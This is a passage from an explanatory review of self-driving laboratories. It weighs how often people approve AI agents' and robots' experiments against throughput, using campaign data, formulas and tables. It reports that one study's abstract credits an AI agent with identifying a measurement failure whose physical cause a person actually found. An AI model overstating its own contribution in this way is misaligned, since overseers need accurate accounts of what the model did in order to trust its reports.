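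The agent's program recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees, a very poor result. It then suggested a mixture with 60% ethanol, although the robot could reach only about 50% with its stock solutions. The program recorded 180 for this mixture, and the search avoided high ethanol levels for the next eight suggestions. The operator approved lowering the ethanol maximum and restarting the search with the valid results.

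The same rule then also gave a score of 180 to two mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best found so far, because a light had moved and the camera software could not find the droplet's edge. The experimentalist traced the fault to the light but did not tell the agent. When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data. The operator approved a corrected program, and the rest of the search ran without failures.

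Approving small steps did not prevent these errors. A mixture with less than 20% ethanol looks reasonable on its own, so a person reviewing it would have had little reason to suspect the program. To catch the errors, the reviewer would have had to ask how the program treated failures, ideally before the first measurement. The agent corrected how the program recorded failures, but a person found the physical cause, although the abstract credits the agent with identifying and correcting a measurement failure.

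The best mixture reached 67.8 degrees. The agent concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach the target, and recommended repeating measurements and trying a different formulation. It could recommend leaving the approved candidate space, but a person had to decide whether to do so.

The second campaign used a flow reactor, in which chemicals react while moving through narrow tubing under a lamp. The operator supplied the available chemicals and their ranges, and the agent built a search with seven variables. The agent also found a mistake in the operator's limits, which allowed any light intensity from 0% to 100% even though the lamp had only five settings.

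Before any hardware ran, the agent wrote out a sample request for the operator to inspect. A technician also had to confirm that the vials were in the right positions. This division made sense because the operator could judge the chemistry from the request, but only someone at the robot could see the vials.

The operator wanted a high yield and "greener" conditions, but did not say how to measure greenness. The agent devised a score that penalised the use of catalyst, reagents and light. Möller and colleagues note that it resembled scores that people had designed for earlier campaigns. Even so, the agent made a value judgement that people had made in those campaigns. How heavily to penalise light compared with catalyst depends on what a laboratory pays for each and what it considers wasteful.

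After 20 valid experiments, the operator dropped the green score and asked the agent to optimize yield alone. The agent transferred the earlier results to a new search, and three more experiments raised the best yield from 48.5% to 58.8%. The green score of the best recipe fell from 82.5 to 74.4. Changing the goal was a major human decision made mid-campaign, and it would not appear in a record of the initial approval alone.

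People stayed closely involved in other ways. Over the campaign's five days and eight hours, the operator sent the agent 69 messages, or three for every valid experiment. Some of these were questions, so the count overstates the number of approvals. For instance, when the first experiment gave a yield of zero, the operator asked the agent to investigate. The agent examined the raw measurement and found no sign of the product, which suggested that the reaction had failed, not the measurement.

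The equipment was in use for 34 hours and idle for 94. Most of the idle time was nights and a 45-hour stop for hardware preparation. The agent took 2 hours and 16 minutes.

Möller and colleagues compared this campaign with one that people had directed on the same equipment, also using Bayesian optimisation. The agent's campaign used 23 experiments rather than 50 and cost 13% less in total, but the human-directed campaign reached a yield of 70.9%. At equal spending on consumables, the human-directed campaign still had the higher yield, at 63.9% to 58.8%. The agent's recipe used less material per unit of product, so which campaign did better depends on the goal.

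A July 2026 catalyst study by Andrew Cooper, whose group built the mobile robotic chemist, and colleagues compared human chemists with an agent. The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning for 160 experiments, while the agent needed about one hour. But the agent concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that people found only by inspecting its work. The chemists explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average than the ones from two separate agent runs. Limits on ingredients and budget would not have caught the agent's errors, because a recipe can be within the limits even if the agent chose it for a bad reason.

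## How approval granularity related to reported speed

An approval slows a laboratory only while a machine that could be working stands idle. Suppose a person releases b experiments at a time. If the batch takes E hours to run and the machine then waits w hours for the next approval,

throughput = b / (E + w)

A robot that runs eight one-hour experiments and then waits eight hours for a decision completes eight experiments every 16 hours, half as many as it would if nobody had to approve them.

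Waiting for approval reduces the laboratory's total output less if the robot has other approved work to run. With five hours of another project's experiments in the queue, the same robot would be idle for only three of the eight hours. The campaign that needs the approval would still be delayed by all eight.

### An approver who works office hours

Suppose a campaign runs 96 one-hour experiments on one machine, starting at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The approver decides instantly, but only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays.

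| Experiments per approval | Approvals | Working days | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 12 | 15 days 8 hours |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 days 12 hours |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 days |
| 96 | 1 | 4 | 4 days |

With single approvals, the machine can start an experiment every hour from nine until four, or eight a day, and is then idle until the next morning. A batch of 12 runs until nine in the evening, so the laboratory completes one batch per working day. A batch of 24 ends at nine the next morning, just as the approver arrives, so the machine is never idle and dropping the last three approvals would save no time.

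A bigger batch can make a campaign slower. A batch of 32 would end at 5 p.m., as the approver leaves, and the campaign would take five days and eight hours. The starting day also matters. With batches of 24, a campaign that started on a Thursday would sit idle from Saturday morning to Monday morning and take six days.

The approver in this example decides instantly, so the whole delay comes from waiting for them to be available. A laboratory with this problem could seek evening cover, or time its batches to end during office hours, before removing any approvals.

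### What a larger batch costs

Larger batches leave the software fewer chances to learn from earlier results. In a campaign of 96 experiments, it can use all the earlier results to choose what to run next 95 times if experiments run one at a time, but only three times if they run in batches of 24.

Over a full working week, approving experiments in batches of 24 allows 120 experiments, while approving them one at a time allows 40. A batch search could therefore need up to three times as many experiments to find a good result and still finish as early. It would then use up to three times as much material, which matters little for coloured water but would be unacceptable for a rare tissue sample.

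Feedback also helps more at some points in a campaign than at others. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed studies that compared software's choices with a reference method such as random search. The software's advantage typically peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrank because random search eventually covers the space of possible experiments. This suggests using small batches early in a campaign and larger ones later.

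It also suggests when a person might review whether to continue. For the mobile robotic chemist's ten variables, the peak would come after 100 to 200 experiments. In their replays, Burger and colleagues needed an average of 161 experiments to get close to the maximum, within that range. The real campaign, however, ran 688.

### Reviewing time at real laboratories

None of the teams measured how much an extra approval would have slowed their campaign, but the formula gives rough estimates. The review times below are assumptions, and the slowdowns are calculated from published figures.

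| Laboratory | Assumed review | Calculated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | One hour before each four-day experiment | About 1% more time |
| A-Lab, every recipe | Five minutes for each of 353 | 29 reviewer hours |
| A-Lab, every target | Five minutes for each of 57 | Under five reviewer hours |
| Ada, first campaign | Five minutes for each 20-minute film | 20% fewer films per hour |
| Toronto dye campaign | 15 minutes for each 15-minute measurement | Half as many measurements per hour |

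The 1% figure for Adam is correct only if one hour is enough to check everything the robot starts that day. An hour would be enough to check the hypotheses, the controls and the plate design, but not every well.

At the A-Lab, 29 hours of reading patterns over 17 days is less than two hours a day, and the reader would rarely delay the robots. Szymanski and colleagues heated each batch slowly to 300 °C, then faster to its final temperature, and held it there for four hours. A recipe at 1,000 °C takes about seven hours before the furnace begins to cool. A person could read several patterns from the previous batch in that time.

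But five minutes may be too short for a difficult pattern. If each pattern took an hour, reading all 353 would take almost 21 hours a day and require a team. Reading only one pattern per target would take about three and a half hours a day. Deciding in advance which results to check thoroughly therefore helps a laboratory more when each check takes longer.

Approving each batch separately would have slowed the mobile robotic chemist more. According to the University of Liverpool's *Experiment too big?*, the robot worked for 172 of the campaign's 192 hours. It averaged one batch of 16 samples every four hours. If each batch had needed approval in office hours, the robot could have started one at 9 a.m. and another at 1 p.m., and the 43 batches would have taken 22 working days instead of eight calendar days. This assumes that the batches ran one after another, but the real robot overlapped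 them. Approving six batches each morning would have kept the robot busy until the next morning, at least on weekdays.

In the Toronto replays, waiting 16 minutes for a person to approve each measurement would have cancelled out the time the agent saved by choosing which well to measure next. Liu and colleagues assumed 15 minutes for each measurement. The agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning in campaigns of 8 to 24 measurements, so it added little delay. It typically found the best well in seven measurements, which saved nearly two hours over a random order.

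### The campaigns side by side

The table lists the main campaigns with a known number of physical experiments. Rates are total experiments divided by days unless otherwise noted, and "not reported" means the published account has no usable figure.

| Campaign | Main sign-off points | Experiments | Days | Experiments per day | Unattended time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | Question and model; final conclusions | 26,495 growth curves | Not reported | Up to 1,000 (capacity) | A few days (capability) |
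| Eve's learning rounds, 2015 | Tests and learning method; final claims | 288 compounds | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ada, 2019 | Ranges and score | 35 films, twice | Under 1.25 each | At least 28 | About 2 h 20 min |
| Mobile robotic chemist, 2020 | Ingredients and ranges | 688 | 8 | 86 | Not reported |
| Ada, 2022 | Ranges and limits; final compromise | 253 films in four campaigns | Not reported | About 48 while running | 20 to 30 h |
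| A-Lab, 2023 | Target list; final analysis | 353 | 17 | 21 | Not reported |
| Boston shells, 2024 | Set-up, then changes while it ran | 25,387 | About 730 | 35 | Not reported |
| Droplet map, 2025 | Ranges, cut-off and budget | 72 | About 4 hours | 432 at that pace | Not reported |
| Robin, 2025 | Test, drugs and doses, with choices in each round | 15 drug candidates | Not reported | Not reported | None, people did the bench work |
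| GPT-5 at Ginkgo, 2026 | Goal and protocol; changes between rounds | 28,008 recipes | About 180 | 156 | Not reported |
| Toronto dye, 2026 | One approval, then an order to measure every well | 20 | Not reported | 37 at the pace of its longest stretch without a message | Up to 8 h 27 min |
| Flow reactor, 2026 | Program and first request; changed goal | 23 | 5.3 | 4 | Not reported |

There is no relation between approvals and speed once the differences among these laboratories are taken into account. Ginkgo's staff intervened between rounds far more than the A-Lab's did, yet Ginkgo's robots ran more than seven times as many experiments a day. The obvious reason is that a Ginkgo plate held 78 recipes, each in four copies, while an A-Lab furnace held eight crucibles and took most of a day per run.

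The first Ada campaign and the A-Lab had similar rates for different reasons. Ada made one film at a time, and each took 20 minutes. The A-Lab's samples took hours, but it heated up to 32 at once. Adam's experiments took four days each, but it could start 1,000 a day because yeast grows unattended in small wells. Assay length and the number of samples run in parallel therefore explain most of the differences in rate, and approval granularity may explain none of them.

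Autonomy levels do not help explain reported speed either. Wu and colleagues place Adam, Ada and the A-Lab at the same level, the second highest of five, but Adam's capacity was almost fifty times the rate the A-Lab achieved.

Ada's two campaigns are a slightly better comparison because the level of approval stayed the same. The second could run unattended for about ten times as long, but while running it made two films an hour, down from three, so longer unattended time does not necessarily mean higher throughput.

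The share of time a system spent working is a fairer measure than experiments per day, because it doesn't depend on how long an experiment takes. This figure is available for only four campaigns. The mobile robotic chemist worked about 90% of the time and the Boston system about 60%. Ada worked at least 39% of the time in its first campaign, if each film took exactly 20 minutes. The flow reactor was in use 27% of the time.

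That low figure partly reflects the 45-hour stop for hardware preparation, so it does not show how much close supervision slowed the work. Without the stop, the reactor would have been in use 41% of the time, about the same as the minimum for Ada, where nobody approved individual films. The agent might have used some of the idle nights productively if it had had permission to continue, but the published times do not separate waiting for a decision from waiting for someone to load a vial.

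### When the clock starts and what counts as an experiment

Reported campaign times usually leave out preparation. ChemistryViews reports that the mobile robotic chemist's workflow took about two years to set up and that the team first screened 30 candidates. Spread over two years, its 688 experiments come to less than one a day, slower than the two a day the team estimated for a person. Judging the system by this rate alone would be unfair because other projects can reuse the robot and its procedures, but the rate matters to anyone planning a single campaign.

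Much of the set-up work went into making the robot reliable. Andrew Cooper told Chemistry World that it took a year to get from several failures a day to runs of several days. The campaign involved about 6,500 separate operations, or more than 800 a day. To have an even chance of getting through a day without a failure, the robot could fail no more than about once in 1,200 operations. Until it was that reliable, removing approvals would have saved very little time, because somebody had to be there anyway.

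The human baseline also varies. *Infrastructure First* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots in the Global South, estimates that one person can run no more than about ten reactions a day in many kinds of organic synthesis. The mobile robotic chemist's 86 experiments a day are 43 times its own team's estimate for a person, but less than nine times the ten-a-day figure. Neither ratio is wrong, because the tasks differ, but a reader who saw only the first would expect a far larger speedup from a robot in an organic chemistry laboratory than the second suggests.

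*Infrastructure First* also cites a platform that can form up to 6,048 films a day, and Brown and colleagues describe a solar-cell line with an estimated 216 devices per workday. Both figures are capacities, so a campaign that pauses for analysis, supplies or approval will produce less. If reports also gave actual output, the difference would help show how much these pauses slowed the work.

"Experiment" can mean very different amounts of work. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a review that includes laboratories on Earth, describes a system called CAMEO that chose X-ray measurements on existing samples. Similarly, people had already made all the mixtures that the Toronto agent measured. Both systems would look slow next to a pipetting robot and fast next to the A-Lab, but a laboratory couldn't use either comparison to decide how often to ask for approval.

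Zhang and colleagues propose that every throughput report give the batch duration, the number of parallel devices, and the losses from failures and retries, and that authors avoid direct ratios between unequal workloads. Most of the rows above fail to meet at least one of these recommendations. The proposal does not mention time spent waiting for people, which anyone studying approvals would also need.

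### Three measures of speed that can disagree

A laboratory can be fast because it runs many experiments or because it needs few. The acceleration factor measures the second:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the tested method needs

The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result. Random search is the most common reference because its average progress is easy to calculate. Suppose the target is any recipe in the best 1% of the space. Each random experiment misses with a probability of 0.99, so n experiments all miss with a probability of 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about one half at n = 69. A method with an acceleration factor of six would need 11 or 12 experiments for the same chance of success.

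Waiting time doesn't affect this ratio. If someone took a month to approve each of those 12 experiments, the acceleration factor would still be six.

Adesiji and colleagues list 33 published acceleration factors, from 1.3 to 100, with a median of six. Only seven come from physical campaigns that teams ran for the comparison, while 19 come from replays of stored data or models fitted to such data, and seven from computational models. Every entry compares ways of choosing experiments. None compares a campaign that needed approvals with one that didn't, so the median can't be used to estimate what a laboratory gains by removing people.

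Only two of the 33 factors use people as the reference. In one, a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In the other, an electrolyte problem, the table lists random search as 1.3 times as fast as people. These are the smallest factors in the list, but two problems, one of them with a single variable, are too few to generalise from.

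The same campaign can have different acceleration factors depending on the target. Gongora and colleagues compared a self-driving laboratory with a fixed grid of designs in a search for tough 3D-printed structures. The acceleration factor is 18 if the target is the grid's best structure and 56 if it is the best structure the software found. Yet at the same number of experiments, the self-driving laboratory's best result was at most about 1.2 times as good as the grid's.

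Ada's factor of 100, the highest in the list, comes from a computer model that MacLeod and colleagues fitted to the palladium results. In that model, without measurement noise, the software needed fewer than 100 samples to beat 10,000 random ones. The advantage shrank when the team added noise. The team never ran the random search in the real laboratory, where it would have taken nearly seven months at two films an hour.

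Most readers want to know how long it takes to get a result they can rely on. That depends on both measures and on the checking afterwards:

time to a confirmed result = reference experiments ÷ (acceleration factor × throughput) + confirmation time

Suppose a reference search needs 600 experiments, and three invented laboratories tackle the same problem.

| Laboratory | Experiments per day | Acceleration factor | Search | Confirmation | Total |
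|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast robots | 100 | 2 | 3 days | 30 days | 33 days |
| B, careful choices | 10 | 10 | 6 days | 30 days | 36 days |
| C, checks during the search | 20 | 5 | 6 days | 10 days | 16 days |

Campaign A has the highest throughput and campaign B the highest acceleration factor, but campaign C confirms its result first because its staff check doubtful samples while the robots work on others. If confirmation took one day in every campaign, A would finish first. The value of approvals during a campaign depends heavily on how much checking they save at the end, and almost no report measures that saving.

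The A-Lab is the clearest real case of slow confirmation: its experiments took 17 days, and a correction came more than two years later. Sparkes and colleagues reported that Eve could screen more than 10,000 compounds a day, so it could have tested its whole library of 14,400 in a day and a half. Choosing compounds in rounds, with a person starting programs between stages, could save compounds and money but take longer than testing everything.

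### Comparisons within one study

A study that changes only the people's role avoids differences in hardware and field. The closest example is *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (2019), a chemistry experiment by Duros, Grizou and colleagues, who wanted to predict which mixtures would form crystals of a large molecule containing molybdenum and cerium. An automated platform prepared ten mixtures at a time, and the crystals needed a night to grow.

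The researchers compared four ways of choosing the mixtures: an algorithm, people, random search, and a team of a person and the algorithm. In each round, the team's algorithm proposed 20 experiments and the person picked ten to run. Each method ran 100 experiments over ten rounds. The researchers then trained a model on the results and tested how often it predicted crystals correctly across 989 experiments.

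| Who chose | Runs | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | – | 66.5% |
| People | 2 | 66.3% |
| Algorithm | 2 | 71.8% |
| Team | 3 | 75.6% |

The team made about 38 more correct predictions than the algorithm. The people working alone gathered 100 new results but had not improved by the end, so the team did well even though its human members would probably have done poorly by themselves. One explanation is that people are better at rejecting a bad proposal than at thinking up a good one. Duros and colleagues similarly suggest that working with the algorithm offsets people's individual habits.

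The result is promising but tentative, because there were only two or three runs of each method and the team's results varied more than the algorithm's. The team's method also differed from the algorithm's in two ways, since its software proposed twice as many experiments and people chose which to run. Picking ten of the 20 proposals at random would have shown whether the human choice mattered, but none of the four methods did that. The team's lead in one measure, the volume of the space in which crystals had formed, appeared only after about 50 experiments, so a study half as long might have found no difference.

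Duros and colleagues held the number of experiments constant and did not report how long people took to choose them. Their comparison therefore measured whether human selection improved what the laboratory learned, but not how much time it added. The delay was probably small, because the laboratory ran ten experiments a day and crystals grew overnight. Someone could have spent an hour in the morning choosing the next ten without reducing the number of rounds.

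In this design, the person also had to reject half of every list. This requires more involvement than most sign-off points do, so its benefits may not carry over to an approver who can simply click "accept".

Adesiji and colleagues describe a larger test of people against software, run by Shields and colleagues. Fifty chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each tried to raise the yield of a reaction, using stored results from a ten-dimensional space. The chemists' yields were 15% higher during the first five experiments, but the optimiser was ahead on average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

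People would therefore have done better than the software in a campaign limited to five experiments, but worse in one limited to 50. In a long enough campaign, chemists could pick the first few experiments and the software the rest as a compromise, as MacLeod and colleagues did in the palladium campaign. The comparison of chemists with software provides no evidence about people who review the software's choices, because the chemists replaced the software altogether.

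Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring time. In the catalyst study by Cooper and his colleagues, reasoning time works out to 13 minutes per experiment for the chemists and about 23 seconds for the agent. A 13-minute wait would reduce throughput by 18% on a machine that runs one experiment an hour, but would make almost no difference to Adam's four-day experiments. However, these chemists were devising experiments, which probably takes longer than approving them. Several people can also reason at once, so person-hours don't equal a robot's idle time.

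The flow-reactor study compared the agent's campaign with one that people directed. But people took part in both, and the campaigns differed in search software, number of variables, and who supervised, so the difference in results can't be attributed to approval.

None of these studies varied approval granularity while keeping everything else the same, and none recorded how long a machine stood idle waiting for a person's decision.

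### The case for more human involvement

A slower laboratory can still reach its goal first if people improve the choice of experiments. Suppose software alone needs 100 one-hour experiments and a reviewer cuts this to 80. The campaign saves time as long as the reviewer spends less than 15 minutes on each experiment. For experiments that take a day, the limit is six hours. Duros and colleagues' result gives some support for such a gain, though they measured accuracy after 100 experiments, not the number of experiments saved.

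The gain may be larger when people change the model instead of individual experiments. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory that tested 30 catalysts in parallel in two hours, searching for ones that turn carbon dioxide into other chemicals. Scientists could display the inner workings of the software's model as curves, and they edited some of the curves directly to include what they knew about the chemistry. One such edit can affect every later choice, and the robots can keep working while someone makes it. The account gives no comparison with an unedited model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

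*The future of self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that people should mainly help design whole workflows and the measure of success. This fits the failures in earlier campaigns. An approver who noticed that failed measurements were being scored as very poor results, or that a score ignored gaps in a film, could prevent far more wasted experiments than one who rejected an unpromising recipe.

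More checking also makes sense when the final analysis is slow. Reviewing all of the A-Lab's targets during the campaign would have taken only about seven working days, even at an hour per target.

### The case for less

Approving experiments one at a time slows a campaign proportionally more when the experiments are short. If a measurement takes 15 minutes and its review takes another 15, the reviewer has to halve the number of experiments needed just to break even. Few reviewers could do that, and none could do it at night. Sparkes and colleagues list the ability to run outside working hours among the robots' advantages, and the office-hours example shows how much of that running time would be lost if every experiment needed its own approval.

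Software has also become good enough at routine choices that a person may have little to add. *Adaptive Optimization of Chemical Reactions with Minimal Experimental Information* describes a program that tunes reaction conditions after testing a tiny random sample of them, and reports that it performed comparably to human experts in double-blind competitions. In Shields and colleagues' test, the average chemist was behind the optimiser after 15 experiments. A chemist who could veto the optimiser's later proposals might have worsened the search by rejecting unfamiliar conditions that it needed to try.

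Reviewers could instead spend the 29 hours it would take to approve every A-Lab recipe on checking the target list against the literature or measuring the composition of the products. Leeman and colleagues' criticisms concerned the targets and the identification of the products, and approving recipes would not have addressed either.

The argument for fewer approvals is therefore strongest for individual experiments that are short, cheap and safe, and weaker when one decision affects many experiments. If each approval takes a day, approving 96 experiments one at a time delays a campaign by about three months, while approving its measure of success delays it by only a day.

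### What a direct test would need

A laboratory could measure the effect of approval fairly cheaply by running the same search many times on the same equipment and randomly assigning each run to one of three rules: approval of every experiment, approval of every round, or no approval after the start. Matching a colour by mixing liquids would be a suitable task, since each attempt is quick and harmless. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023), Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues explored it as a possible benchmark.

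The log would need four timestamps for each decision: when the software made its proposal, when the machine became free, when the person answered, and when the experiment began. The delay due to approval starts at the later of the first two and ends when the person answers. The log would also need to record what the person changed, because a run in which the person changed nothing can show the delay from approval but none of its possible benefits.

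Zhang and colleagues propose a similar test for automatic safety checks, in which a laboratory would switch the checks off and compare throughput. They restrict this to simulations or test set-ups that have passed a risk assessment. The same restriction should apply to human approvals wherever a bad experiment could hurt someone, so it will be easiest to measure how much approval reduces throughput in the settings where approval matters least.
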